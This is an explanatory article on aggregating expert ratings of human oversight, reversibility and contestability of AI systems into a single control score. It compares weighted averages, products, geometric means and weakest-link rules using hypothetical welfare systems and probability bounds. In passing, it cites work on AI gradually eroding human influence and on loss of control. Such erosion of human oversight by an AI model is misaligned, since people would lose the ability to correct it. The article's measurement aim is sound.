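# Combining ratings of human control over AI into one score: additive, multiplicative and weakest-link rules

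## What a control score combines, and what an aggregation rule does

A control score is a single number for how far people can oversee, correct and contest an AI system, or the use of AI across a whole society. Experts rate several properties, called components, separately, and a formula or procedure called the aggregation rule combines the ratings into the score. Index builders have done the same for democracy and well-being, and call the result a composite indicator. "Control" here means human control over AI in general, not the narrower research programme called "AI control", which is about containing models that their developers do not trust.

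The aggregation rule determines whether strength in one component can make up for failure in another, which is known as compensation. For example, if an AI system has alert human supervisors but no way to appeal its decisions, the same ratings can produce a good score under some rules and a bad one under others.

### Why anyone wants one number

The most obvious reason to combine ratings into one score is to make comparison easier. *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (2026), the methodology of an index that scores countries on their AI governance, acknowledges that a score simplifies complicated legal and social realities, but argues that this is necessary to compare countries.

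Another reason to use a single score is that human control may decline slowly. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that AI could erode human influence over the economy, culture and the state in small steps, while growth and apparent prosperity hide the change. They call for research to estimate the degree of disempowerment. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) raises a similar concern about armed forces, where people might not detect small losses of control until they had already ceded authority. A yearly score would at least let people plot the trend.

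Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*, propose a "meaningful human control" score from 0 to 1, with a pass mark, for cyber weapons that pick their own targets. The score is a weighted sum of five ratings: how well the deploying state understands the weapon, how well it can predict, override and later audit it, and how much time it has to intervene. Override has the largest weight, 0.30. The pass mark rises with the chance that the target is civilian, from 0.875 at 85% to 0.98 for a wholly civilian target. Nayak and colleagues describe the weights as illustrative, but under their draft treaty language, a state could escape responsibility for harm only if its weapon had scored above the pass mark and the harm came from an action outside the weapon's programmed limits.

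A good overall score can hide a failed component, which is called masking. Nayak and colleagues point out that under the same proposal, a weapon with perfect ratings on four dimensions and only 0.60 on override scores 0.88 and passes, although their own standard for override is about 0.93. They propose checking each dimension as well as the total, which implies that the total is not sufficient on its own.

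A single number can also hide a change in how people oversee an AI. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's Claude models, found that new users of its coding agent let it run without approving each action in roughly 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every step to watching and stepping in, and a single oversight rating could stay the same throughout that shift.

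*R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, reports eight measures of an agent's behaviour and deliberately does not combine them. That is reasonable for a reader who has time to consider all eight. But someone who has to rank ten systems, or say yes or no to one, will combine the measures anyway. Requiring a system to pass every measure, for example, is an aggregation rule. If they apply a rule only in their head, nobody else can inspect it.

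### The three components

**Oversight capacity** is people's ability to notice and understand what an AI system does, and to intervene. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the EU institutions' privacy authority, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), lists four conditions for oversight to work. The operator needs a way to override the system, enough information to judge its decisions, the freedom to go against it, and intentions that fit the role.

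Poland's employment service is an example of low human control. Between 2014 and 2019, an algorithm sorted job seekers into three categories that determined how much support they got. The rules allowed advisers to override the category, but advisers had excessive workloads and too little training, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. A rater who visited the offices would score human control at roughly 0.1 or 0.2, while one who read only the rules might score it higher. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026), for instance, rates policies on a five-step scale whose top step is a mandatory human in the loop for all critical decisions. A country could reach that step even if its offices worked like Poland's.

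As an example of a high case, the EDPS briefing gives X-ray screening with Threat Image Projection, software that shows screeners fictional threats at unpredictable moments and reports at once which ones they caught. This keeps screeners alert and yields a detection rate. *R-BED* gives human oversight credit only after a test with planted errors at a realistic workload, and gives no credit for a reviewer who cannot block or reverse anything. An expert could start from such a detection rate and lower it if the reviewer lacks authority or time. Rates of agreement between human and machine are a poor substitute for a detection rate. Spanish police followed the recommendations of VioGén, a tool that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases, which could mean that the tool is good or that nobody was really checking it.

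**Reversibility** is how far people can undo an AI system's actions, or their own reliance on it. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort the actions of AI agents into five classes: no effect, restorable, compensable, hard to recover and irreversible. Exact restoration requires that someone has a full record of the earlier state, that the agent or person acting can write it back without help, and that no outsider has seen or acted on the changed state. An edit to a private file with a saved copy meets all three requirements and should be rated near 1. A message to outsiders fails the third, even if the sender deletes it, and should be rated 0. The file's rating can fall if someone else edits it later. In all of Waghmare and Sufi's trials where a colleague had edited the file after the agent did, restoring the saved copy erased the colleague's work.

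Reliance on a system needs to be assessed separately, because each of the system's actions might be reversible even when the dependence on it is not. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes an organisation that keeps the authority to shut a system down but has no acceptable way to run essential services afterwards.

Scoring a whole system from its individual actions already requires an aggregation rule. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of its agents' actions appeared irreversible, or about 8,000 in a sample of just under a million. The system would score 0.99 if rated by its share of reversible actions, but 0 if rated by its worst action.

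**Contestability** is how far affected people can challenge an AI decision and get it changed. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) defines it more narrowly, as only the information that a person could use to demand that a decision be revoked. A lender could meet the narrower definition by handing over the whole file and then ignoring the complaint, so a control score needs the broader one. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) gives a practical test for this: the affected person can see how to challenge the decision, gets a prompt and impartial reconsideration, and receives an explanation and a remedy that make sense. Contestability would be rated high for a rejected loan applicant who has all of this.

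For the low case, suppose the lender discloses only the rejection. Article 22(3) of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right to contest certain fully automated decisions, but *Explainable AI Isn't Enough!* (2026) argues that this right is effectively meaningless without access to evidence. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) defines four levels that raters can use. "Strong" means clear rights, accessible procedures and demonstrated use, "adequate" allows minor practical limits, "strained" means that channels formally exist but have significant barriers, and "failing" means that no effective channel exists. An expert could score these levels 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0, but the equal gaps are an assumption because the definitions only rank the levels.

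### Oversight is not the same as control

Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, complain that regulators use "oversight" and "control" interchangeably, and they separate the two by timing and purpose. Control is operational. People build it in beforehand or exercise it while the system runs, to prevent failures. Examples are a sandbox, a hard limit and a person who must approve each action. Oversight happens after the fact, or at the level of management and policy. It detects failures, repairs them or creates incentives against the next one, through measures such as accident reports and appeals to a human reviewer. Oversight that aims to prevent failures also needs control. If testers find a dangerous flaw before release, someone must have the means to fix or block it.

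The EDPS briefing uses "human oversight" differently, to mean mainly real-time monitoring with the power to intervene. Manheim and Homewood would call much of this control. An AI system with complete logs but no stop button would therefore rate well on oversight by their definition and badly by the briefing's. A control score in the broad sense covers both oversight and control as Manheim and Homewood define them. Its oversight capacity component also includes both noticing a problem, which they would call oversight, and stopping it in time, which they would call control.

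Their analysis also shows that the components depend on one another. They write that the main limit on after-the-fact oversight is whether anyone can reverse the action or lessen its consequences. Banks sometimes miss a fraud as it happens but can still correct it by reversing the transaction. A perfect appeals process would help much less if an AI agent had already published someone's medical records.

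### Four formulas and three systems

Let *o*, *r* and *c* stand for the ratings of oversight capacity, reversibility and contestability, each between 0 and 1. The basic formulas are:

- **Weighted average** (the additive rule): *w*₁*o* + *w*₂*r* + *w*₃*c*, where the weights add up to 1. With equal weights this is (*o* + *r* + *c*) / 3.
- **Product** (the multiplicative rule): *o* × *r* × *c*.
- **Geometric mean** (the product brought back to the original scale): the cube root of *o* × *r* × *c*.
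- **Minimum** (the weakest-link rule): the lowest of *o*, *r* and *c*.

A threshold rule requires a component to reach a set minimum, regardless of the other components' scores. It can be used alone or combined with an additive, multiplicative or weakest-link rule.

Three hypothetical systems decide on welfare benefits. System A has attentive staff who can easily correct payments, but claimants have almost no way to challenge a decision. System B is middling in all three respects. System C has excellent staff and an excellent process for correcting payments, but its appeals process only partly works.

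| System | Ratings (*o*, *r*, *c*) | Average | Product | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.63 | 0.08 | 0.43 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.22 | 0.60 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.95, 0.95, 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.77 | 0.5 |

The average ranks them C, A, B. The geometric mean ranks them C, B, A, and the minimum ranks them B, C, A. (The product always gives the same order as the unweighted geometric mean, because taking a root does not change which number is larger, but its scores look harsher and tend to shrink as index builders add components.) An official buying the best of the three would choose C under the average or the geometric mean and B under the minimum. An official choosing only between A and B would take A under the average and B under the geometric mean or the minimum.

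*Conditions and methods for creating composite indices of sustainable and inclusive wellbeing* (2026) recommends a quick test of how strongly a rule penalizes imbalance, which is to compare an uneven profile with an even one that has the same average. The even counterpart of A scores 0.63 on every component. A gets 100% of that score under the average, 68% under the geometric mean, and 16% under the minimum. The geometric mean therefore still lets high components offset low ones to a considerable extent. It prevents this completely only when a component is zero, which is why *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) uses it for a score in which every component represents something necessary.

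### Facts or meaning?

Which of these disagreements are about facts, and which are about what "control" means?

Sometimes the facts determine which aggregation rule is correct. Manheim and Homewood suggest a simple measure of supervision, coverage × detection × remediation. Suppose that monitoring covers 90% of failures, that staff detect 90% of those, and that they repair 10% of the ones they detect. Then they repair 8.1% of all failures. Averaging the three rates would give 63%, which is wrong because the detection rate is a share of the failures covered and the repair rate is a share of those detected. The three components of a control score are not shares of one another in this way, so arithmetic alone does not determine the rule.

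Evidence could help settle part of the dispute over A and B. Researchers could count the wrong decisions that A's staff miss but an appeal would have caught. If staff find nearly all the wrong decisions by themselves, the lack of an appeals process leads to few wrong outcomes for claimants, and A's respectable average is a fairly good guide to errors. If many remain that an appeal would have caught, the average makes A look better than it is.

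Wallach, Desai and Pangakis (2024), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, observe that machine learning researchers tend to go straight from a vague concept to a measuring instrument without defining the concept. An aggregation rule is part of the instrument, so choosing one can settle the definition of control without anyone having argued for it. A pass mark has a similar problem. Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, in *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the report of a 2025 research seminar, conclude that any threshold for "sufficient" oversight requires a normative judgment.

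Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and they insist that it is always relative to who has it. By that definition, the agency that runs System A may be firmly in control, while a claimant who cannot challenge its decisions has very little control, even if every decision happens to be correct. Counting errors will not show whose control the score should report.

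## Necessary conditions, substitutes and backups

The aggregation rule should depend on how the components relate to one another. If control disappears whenever one component is missing, the rule should not let the others make up for its absence. If one component can substitute for another, the rule should give credit for having either.

Munck, Møller and Skaaning point out in *Conceptualization and Measurement* that a definition that only lists attributes is incomplete, because the relations among the attributes can be key to the meaning. Two agencies could agree that control consists of oversight capacity, reversibility and contestability, and still disagree about whether people control a system that has no appeals process.

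### Two ways to build a concept

The political scientist Gary Goertz's *Social Science Concepts* (2006) contrasts two ways of building a concept, one of which uses necessary conditions. *Two-Level Theories and Fuzzy Sets* (Goertz and Mahoney 2004) gives the example of Theda Skocpol's definition of a social revolution, which requires rapid transformations of both the state and the class structure, and class revolts from below. An upheaval that lacks any of these is not a social revolution, however dramatic it is otherwise. Dul, who has written a guide to finding necessary conditions in data, states the general principle that without the condition the outcome is certain to be absent, and nothing else can compensate.

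The other way is "family resemblance", an idea from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. Members of a family tend to share features, but no single feature appears in all of them. Similarly, a case belongs to the concept if it has enough of the features. The political scientist James Fearon describes ethnic groups this way, listing seven typical features, including common descent, a shared culture and a homeland. The weakness of this approach is that "enough" is vague, and critics of Fearon's list complained that it was unclear how many of the seven features a group needed.

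Each structure implies a rule. For necessary conditions Goertz recommends the minimum. For family resemblance, Goertz and Mahoney add up the features and cap the total at 1:

score = min(*X*₁ + *X*₂ + … , 1)

The number of features required determines how much each can contribute. If two features out of four are enough, each counts for at most 0.5, so any two complete features give a full score.

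Suppose any two of the three control components were enough for a full score. Halving each rating, adding the results and capping the total at 1 gives 0.95 for System A, 0.90 for B and 1 for C. A's nearly useless appeals process barely lowers its score. If a full score requires all three components, the formula divides each rating by three and becomes the ordinary average. Averaging therefore gives partial credit to a system that has only some of the components. A system with two perfect components and one at zero scores 0.67 under the average, but 0 under a rule that treats every component as necessary.

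Scholars often define a concept by one rule and measure it by another. Møller and Skaaning (2011), in *Requisites of Democracy*, report Goertz's finding that almost all of the leading definitions of democracy treat the parts as necessary, but most of the scholars who proposed them then add or average the parts. This mismatch can change the results considerably. Møller and Skaaning re-sorted the 92 developing countries in one study, keeping its cut-off but applying it to political rights and civil liberties separately instead of to their average. The number of democracies in 1999 fell from 21 to 11.

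Scholars also disagree about whether the product suits necessary conditions. Goertz prefers the minimum because, under multiplication, a high rating on one component still offsets a low rating on another. Møller and Skaaning instead follow a classification by Munck in which the product allows no compensation and the geometric mean allows some. Goertz seems to be right here, since the product and the geometric mean always rank systems in the same order. But he is less strict in *Exercises* (Goertz 2022), where he tells students that a truly necessary condition calls for multiplication instead of addition.

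### Substitutes inside a necessary component

A component can be necessary even if there are several ways to supply it. Goertz and Mahoney find this structure in Elinor Ostrom's work on how communities manage shared resources. In their simplified version of her theory, a community needs both monitoring and sanctions, but members or paid agents can do the monitoring, and the community's own officials or paid police can impose the sanctions. A matching score would take the better form of monitoring and the better form of sanction, then use the lower of the two results. A village would lose no points for lacking paid guards if its members watched one another closely.

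Critics can confuse the levels by treating one route to a necessary condition as necessary itself. Michael Burawoy objected that Skocpol had not shown international pressure to be necessary for a state to break down. On Goertz and Mahoney's reading, she did not need to, because she treated it as one of several routes to breakdown, and only breakdown was necessary for revolution. The designers of a control index could make the same mistake by requiring both an in-house reviewer and an outside auditor where either would catch the errors.

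The levels also differ in how much overlap is desirable. In *Social Science Concepts and Measurement*, Goertz (2020) argues that the defining parts of a concept should cover all of it without duplicating one another, but that redundancy is good among indicators of a single part. Three tests of whether staff are alert should give similar results, and averaging them reduces the effect of a fluke in any one test. This reason for averaging doesn't apply to alertness and the right to appeal, because they are different parts of human control.

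### Ratings as probabilities

Engineers face a similar choice when they calculate the reliability of a machine. Some parts must all work for the machine to run. Others are backups, and one working part is enough. The same calculations apply to a control score if each rating is a probability, and the figures below are based on that assumption. A rating of 0.9 for oversight capacity then means that staff notice and can act on nine wrong decisions in ten. An expert who gives a system 0.6 may instead mean that its staff are mediocre in every case, and the figures would not apply to that rating.

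Take *n* components that must all work, with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ. They cannot all work more often than the least reliable one does, so the chance that all of them work is at most the lowest *p*. For the lower limit, consider the failures. Each component fails with probability 1 − *p*, and the chance that at least one fails is greatest when the failures never overlap, in which case it is the sum of the separate failure chances. Subtracting that sum from 1 leaves *p*₁ + … + *p*ₙ − (*n* − 1), or zero if the result is negative. Together:

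max(0, *p*₁ + … + *p*ₙ − (*n* − 1)) ≤ chance that all work ≤ min(*p*₁, … , *p*ₙ)

Mathematicians call these the Fréchet bounds. If the failures are independent, meaning that one component's failure doesn't change the chance of another's, the chance is the product *p*₁ × … × *p*ₙ, which lies between the two bounds.

If any one component is enough, control fails only when every component fails. If the failures are independent, the chance that control succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*₁) × … × (1 − *p*ₙ).

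| System | All must work: lowest possible | All must work: independent | All must work: highest possible | Any one suffices: independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (0.9, 0.9, 0.1) | 0 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.991 |
| B (0.6, 0.6, 0.6) | 0 | 0.22 | 0.60 | 0.936 |
| C (0.95, 0.95, 0.5) | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.999 |

When every component is necessary, the minimum is the most favourable value that the ratings allow, although people often call it harsh because it ignores everything except the worst rating. System B reaches 0.60 only if its three components all fail on the same 40% of decisions. If they fail independently, all three work on only 22% of decisions, and if the failures overlap as little as possible, there may be no decision on which all three work.

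Unless all the components have the same rating, the average is higher than the lowest rating, so it can't be the chance that they all work. System A's average of 0.63 is more than six times the highest possible chance given its ratings.

The bounds also give reason to doubt the ranking of B above C by the minimum. All three of C's components are certain to work on the same decision at least 40% of the time, but B has no such guarantee. An official who chooses B because of its higher minimum is assuming that its components mostly fail on the same decisions.

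### Overlapping failures

Failures that happen at the same time do less harm than separate failures when every component is necessary, but more harm when the components are backups. For example, reviews, corrections and appeals at a welfare office might each stop for one day a month. If the office needs all three, it loses one day of full control when they stop on the same day and three when they stop on different days. If any one of them is enough, the office loses no control when they stop on different days, but claimants have no protection for a day when all three stop together. Goertz and Mahoney give the nuclear triad of aircraft, land-based missiles and submarines as an example of backups. It works because the United States can still strike back after an attack that destroys one or two legs, and it would be much less useful if a single failure could disable all three.

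*Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (Radpour, 2026) applies the backup calculation to AI. It criticizes the conclusion, drawn from a laboratory safety benchmark, that AI models are unsafe because none surpassed 70% at identifying hazards. If a researcher spots 80% of hazards and an AI assistant spots 70%, both miss a hazard in 0.2 × 0.3 = 6% of cases, so together they catch 94%. If the researcher is tired and spots only 50%, the pair still catches 85%.

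These figures assume independent misses. If the assistant finds only hazards that the researcher would have found anyway, it adds nothing and the pair catches 80%. The pair could catch even fewer if the researcher relaxes because the assistant is there. Radpour accepts that errors become correlated when people defer uncritically to an AI, but maintains that they remain largely uncorrelated when the AI only advises or audits. His calculation cannot support that claim because it assumes independence. He also cites a clinical study in which AI support cut diagnostic errors from 22% to 12%. The study is good evidence that a backup can help, but it does not show that the doctors and the AI erred independently.

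### Which components does control need?

**The ability to reverse an error usually doesn't help if nobody notices it.** A welfare office that can correct any payment in seconds will still leave a mistake in place if nobody finds it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as requiring both monitoring and intervention. According to the paper, successful error detection depends on whether the errors are detectable, whether the overseer can identify them, and whether the available interventions work. If one of these conditions fails, strength in the others does not make up for it.

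Most reversals require someone to notice the error, but a designer can sometimes use an automatic limit instead. For example, an office could make every AI-ordered suspension of benefits expire after two weeks unless an official renews it, which would undo some errors that nobody had noticed.

**Does full reversibility excuse weak oversight?** Full reversibility would excuse weak oversight if errors did no harm before they were corrected, but they can. Suppose the office wrongly stops a claimant's payments and restores them in full three months later. By then the claimant may have been evicted, and restoring the payments doesn't undo that. A rater who gives the system full marks for reversibility is therefore assuming that someone will notice errors quickly, which is false when oversight is weak.

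Strong oversight can plausibly make up for poor reversibility. If a reviewer stops every wrong message before an AI agent sends it, nobody needs to recall one. Reversibility is then a backup to prevention, not a necessary condition of control. But this works only if prevention is nearly perfect, since a reviewer who stops 90% of wrong messages still lets through one in ten that can't be recalled.

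**Is contestability a separate safeguard or a route to detection?** Gaube and colleagues describe several layers of oversight in a hospital. A radiologist corrects an individual AI-generated report, a system designer watches for a decline in the AI's performance over many cases, and a compliance officer uses patient reports to order retraining. In the last of these, complaints are a way for the hospital to learn about errors. On that view contestability partly substitutes for staff vigilance, and the two together need reversibility in order to achieve anything. If staff and claimants miss errors independently, the chance of putting a wrong decision right is

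*r* × [1 − (1 − *o*) × (1 − *c*)]

This gives 0.93 for C, 0.82 for A and 0.50 for B. System A's chance was only 0.08 when all three components were necessary and their failures were independent. Both calculations use the same ratings, and the whole difference comes from the assumption about what appeals are for.

Evidence can test part of that premise. If a condition is necessary, no case should combine a low level of the condition with a high level of the outcome, so a plot of one against the other should have an empty corner. Goertz discusses a plot of seventy-five civil wars in which governments that committed a lot of sexual violence almost never had low overall levels of political terror. He concludes that terror is a necessary condition for such violence. Researchers could similarly plot the share of wrong decisions that agencies correct against the quality of their appeals process.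 If some agencies corrected nearly all their wrong decisions without a working appeals process, that would show that contestability is not necessary for correcting errors.

They would not show that claimants can do without contestability. If control includes a claimant's power to challenge even a correct decision, contestability is necessary whatever the error rate, and the formula above is incomplete.

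### Conditions for effective oversight

The same question arises within oversight capacity. The EDPS briefing's four conditions closely match those in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024), which holds that an overseer is effective if and only if all four are present. Its conditions are causal power (the means to intervene), epistemic access (enough knowledge of the situation), self-control (the ability to choose an action and carry it out) and fitting intentions. An overseer whose stop button doesn't work lacks causal power. Someone monitoring a fleet of self-driving cars may lose self-control because the work is so dull that anyone's mind would wander. A racist who oversees a university admissions system and overrides its high rankings of applicants of colour lacks fitting intentions.

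They argue that the first three together make the overseer morally responsible, so effectiveness is moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. Each condition is intuitively necessary, because to avert a risk reliably, a person must have an action available that averts it, know about it, be able to carry it out, and want to.

One objection is that the four conditions describe a single person. In a control room, an analyst may see a danger but lack the power to act, and the operator who has that power may not know about the danger. Neither meets all four conditions, but they can be effective together if they talk to each other. Sterz and colleagues allow several people to share responsibility. For simplicity, they leave out responsibility held by a group as such, but they say the definition could be adapted to include it. Gaube and colleagues expect oversight to be spread over several people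 and often over several organisations. A rater should therefore ask whether the arrangement as a whole meets each condition, rather than whether any one employee meets all four.

Fitting intentions may not be necessary either. An overseer who cares only about a bonus for each confirmed error might catch as many errors as a conscientious one. One reply is that this overseer does intend to reduce risk, if only for the money. Another is that the good results will stop when the bonus does, but this supports only the weaker claim that fitting intentions help keep oversight reliable over time, not that they are necessary for averting a particular harm.

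Sterz and colleagues also say that effectiveness comes in degrees, and that "effective" without qualification means effective enough for the context. They leave open how much is enough. Applying "if and only if" therefore requires someone to set a cut-off for each condition.

In their account, the same factor can undermine several of the four conditions at once, which is a reason not to multiply the ratings. Exhaustion tends to weaken epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions together, and so does automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's output instead of looking for information. If each condition holds 90% of the time, all four hold together 66% of the time when failures are independent, and up to 90% when failures coincide. A shared cause such as exhaustion pushes the true figure towards 90%.

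### Six conditions for legitimate governance

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, the source of the four-level scale that runs from "strong" to "failing", makes a broader claim about necessity. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* sets out six conditions from political theory and calls each of them necessary for legitimate authority over AI. Its ratings for algorithmic sentencing in the United States, where courts use tools such as COMPAS to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend, are as follows:

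| Condition | What it requires | Rating for sentencing tools |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Reasons that the people bound by a decision could accept | Strained |
| Accountability | Visible conduct, a duty to justify it, and consequences | Strained |
| Corrigibility | Effective means to correct, constrain or shut down the AI | Adequate |
| Non-domination | Affected people can challenge, review and override decisions | Strained |
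| Subsidiarity | Authority at the lowest level that can exercise it effectively | Adequate |
| Institutional resilience | Gradual decline under stress instead of sudden collapse | Adequate |

The sentencing case supports treating contestability as a separate component. Public institutions can correct sentencing tools. Wisconsin's supreme court barred judges from using COMPAS as the deciding factor in a sentence, and several jurisdictions have restricted, changed or withdrawn such tools. But defendants cannot inspect the algorithm or contest its input data, and they can challenge its use only through a general appeal. An index that counted contestability only as a way of finding errors might miss these limits on defendants.

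It is harder to accept that all six conditions are necessary. According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, an arrangement that meets five conditions and fails one has "a specific, identifiable deficiency", which is a weaker claim than necessity. If a condition is necessary for legitimate authority, an arrangement without it has no legitimate authority, just as an upheaval without class revolts is not a social revolution for Skocpol. The four-level scale adds another difficulty, because an arrangement rated "strained" partly meets a condition, and someone still has to decide whether that is enough.

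Resilience is the most doubtful necessary condition of the six. A regulator that depends on one office and one budget line could exercise legitimate authority today and collapse next year. Its fragility is a good reason to build backups, but it does not make this year's decisions illegitimate.

The conditions also overlap. Non-domination includes the power to override a decision, and corrigibility includes the power to correct or halt the system, so a missing override could lower both ratings. The product would then count the same defect twice, while the minimum would not change if the lowest rating appeared twice.

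All six conditions depend on overseers being able to evaluate the AI system independently. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* argues that this ability weakens as AI systems become more capable than their overseers, and that legitimacy, accountability and non-domination weaken most because they require people to follow the reasoning under review. If so, those three conditions would tend to fail together, and the chance that all three hold would be closer to their lowest rating than to the product of their ratings.

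## Additive scores and the failed safeguard an average hides

Most index builders who want a single number use a weighted average. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a standard manual for the field, calls this by far the most widespread linear method. The Polity and Freedom House democracy indices also add their component scores.

### Weights are exchange rates

Munda and Nardo (2005), in *Constructing Consistent Composite Indicators*, prove that the ratio of two weights in a weighted sum is an exchange rate between the components, although people who choose weights usually think they are stating how important each component is. If a system's rating on component *j* falls, its rating on component *k* must rise by *w*ⱼ / *w*ₖ times as much to keep the score the same, because each unit lost on *j* lowers the score by *w*ⱼ and each unit gained on *k* raises it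 by *w*ₖ.

For example, Nayak and colleagues' score for cyber weapons gives override a weight of 0.30 and audit a weight of 0.10. If a weapon's override rating falls by 0.1, a state can restore the score by raising the audit rating by 0.3. An expert could agree that override matters three times as much as audit and still reject that swap. The score also falls by the same 0.03 whether override drops from 1.0 to 0.9 or from 0.1 to 0, even though the second drop removes the last means of stopping the weapon.

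Unlike importance, exchange rates depend on the units of measurement. Munda and Nardo imagine a sustainability index in which 100 million euros of extra GDP make up for losing one percentage point of protected species. If the index builders switch to GDP per person, the same trade might be 100 euros per person for one percentage point. The weight on GDP then has to rise considerably, even though nobody thinks income or wildlife has become more or less important.

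Putting every component on a scale from 0 to 1 does not solve this. Suppose all the AI systems under review have reversibility ratings between 0.9 and 1, and the index builder stretches this range to run from 0 to 1. A difference of 0.01 in the old ratings becomes 0.1 in the new ones. Unless the builder also divides reversibility's weight by ten, reversibility now counts ten times as much relative to the other components.

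A large weight does not guarantee a large influence on the ranking either. If every system gets 0.9 for reversibility, that component cannot change the order, whatever its weight. *Ratings and rankings* (2011) compares stated weights with actual influence in six indices and finds a large mismatch in the 2009 Human Development Index, though almost none in the 2010 edition. In most cases, no set of weights could have given the components their intended influence. *Purely analytic composites* (2026) offers an algebraic correction that makes each component's share of the variation in scores match its stated weight, but high ratings still offset low ones.

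Munda and Nardo accept only one way of choosing weights for a sum, which is to ask experts directly how much of one component makes up for a loss in another. For example, an index builder might ask how far contestability must rise to leave people with as much control as before if an agency's oversight capacity falls from 0.8 to 0.7. An answer of 0.2 means that oversight capacity should have twice the weight of contestability. Two such answers are enough for three components, since the weights must add up to 1. The method is laborious and assumes that nobody is uncertain about the ratings, but it reveals when an expert thinks that no rise in contestability would be enough. No set of weights can express that view, so an index builder who hears it should not use a sum.

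For builders who want weights to reflect importance, Munda and Nardo recommend a kind of vote instead, in which one system beats another if it is better on the components that carry more of the weight. With equal weights, this doesn't help with the three hypothetical benefit systems, because it ranks them in the same order as the average. System A (0.9, 0.9, 0.1) beats System B (0.6, 0.6, 0.6) by two components to one, and System C beats both. *Conditions and methods for creating composite indices of sustainable and inclusive wellbeing* makes the same criticism of such methods, that a country that does terribly on one indicator can still win most of its comparisons.

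### The assumption of preferential independence

Adding also requires preferential independence, which means that the rate at which people would trade one component for another must not depend on the levels of the other components. The OECD handbook calls this a very strong condition and gives acid pollution as a case where it fails, because several pollutants together damage plants much more than the sum of their separate effects.

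The components of control can fail it too. Consider the earlier formula for the chance of putting a wrong decision right, *r* × [1 − (1 − *o*) × (1 − *c*)], in which either staff or claimants can find the error but someone must be able to reverse it. Suppose reversibility and contestability both start at 0.6, and reversibility falls by 0.01. In an agency where staff never notice errors, appeals are the only way to find them, and a rise of about 0.01 in contestability makes up for the loss. In an agency where staff find 90% of errors, better appeals help with only the remaining 10%, so contestability has to rise by about 0.16. The trade-off between reversibility and contestability thus differs by a factor of about sixteen depending on how many errors staff find, and no fixed weights can be right for both agencies.

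A plain average requires more than preferential independence, which a product of the components also satisfies, since taking logarithms turns a product into a sum. The average also requires components to trade off at the same rate whether a component is near zero or near full marks. For a safeguard, that is the less plausible of the two assumptions, because losing its last tenth is usually worse than losing its first.

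### The masking proof

Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, proves that any weighted average can hide a failed component. The paper is about software that reads invoices and bank statements. Such software can transcribe nearly every character correctly and still turn 1,250.00 into 12,500.00.

The proof compares two systems under any weighted average of at least two components, with positive weights that add up to 1 and ratings between 0 and 1. System X is rated 0 on a critical component *j*, which has weight *w*ⱼ, and 1 on everything else, so its score is 1 − *w*ⱼ. System Y has the same rating *b* on every component, where *b* is above zero but below 1 − *w*ⱼ, so its score is *b*. X therefore outscores Y, although X has failed completely on the critical component and Y has not.

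Suppose system X is rated 0 on a critical component and 1 on the other two. With equal weights, X scores 0.67 and ranks above any system rated 0.66 on all three. Changing the weights doesn't prevent this. Even if the critical component has a weight of 0.9, X scores 0.1 and ranks above a system rated 0.05 on all three.

The proof shows that masking is always possible, but not that it is common, which depends on how uneven real systems' ratings are. Lonkar still finds composite scores useful for ranking systems that have already met every critical requirement, but objects to using them to decide whether a system has met those requirements.

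### A test for pass marks

The proof gives a quick check for any additive score with a pass mark. A system with a zero on component *j* and full marks elsewhere scores 1 − *w*ⱼ, so **any pass mark at or below 1 − *w*ⱼ allows a system to pass despite failing completely on *j***.

The same arithmetic gives the worst rating that can pass. If the pass mark is *T* and every other component has full marks, the total is 1 − *w*ⱼ(1 − *x*), where *x* is the rating on *j*. Setting this equal to *T* gives

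lowest passing rating on *j* = 1 − (1 − *T*) / *w*ⱼ

or zero if the result is negative. With equal weights:

| Number of components | Score with one zero and the rest perfect | Lowest passing rating, pass mark 0.80 | Lowest passing rating, pass mark 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |

Adding safeguards to an additive index makes masking worse, because each one gets a smaller share of the total and a system can more easily pass without it. Raising the pass mark can compensate, but it can also reject systems that have no failed safeguard. With ten equally weighted safeguards, a system rated 0 on one and 1 on the rest averages 0.90, and a pass mark high enough to reject it also rejects a system rated 0.9 on all ten.

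The figures in the table are the extreme case, because real systems rarely have full marks on everything else. But the effect remains strong with more realistic ratings. *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models* gives the example of four equally weighted components, three rated 0.9 and one rated zero, which still average about 0.68.

### The score for autonomous cyber weapons

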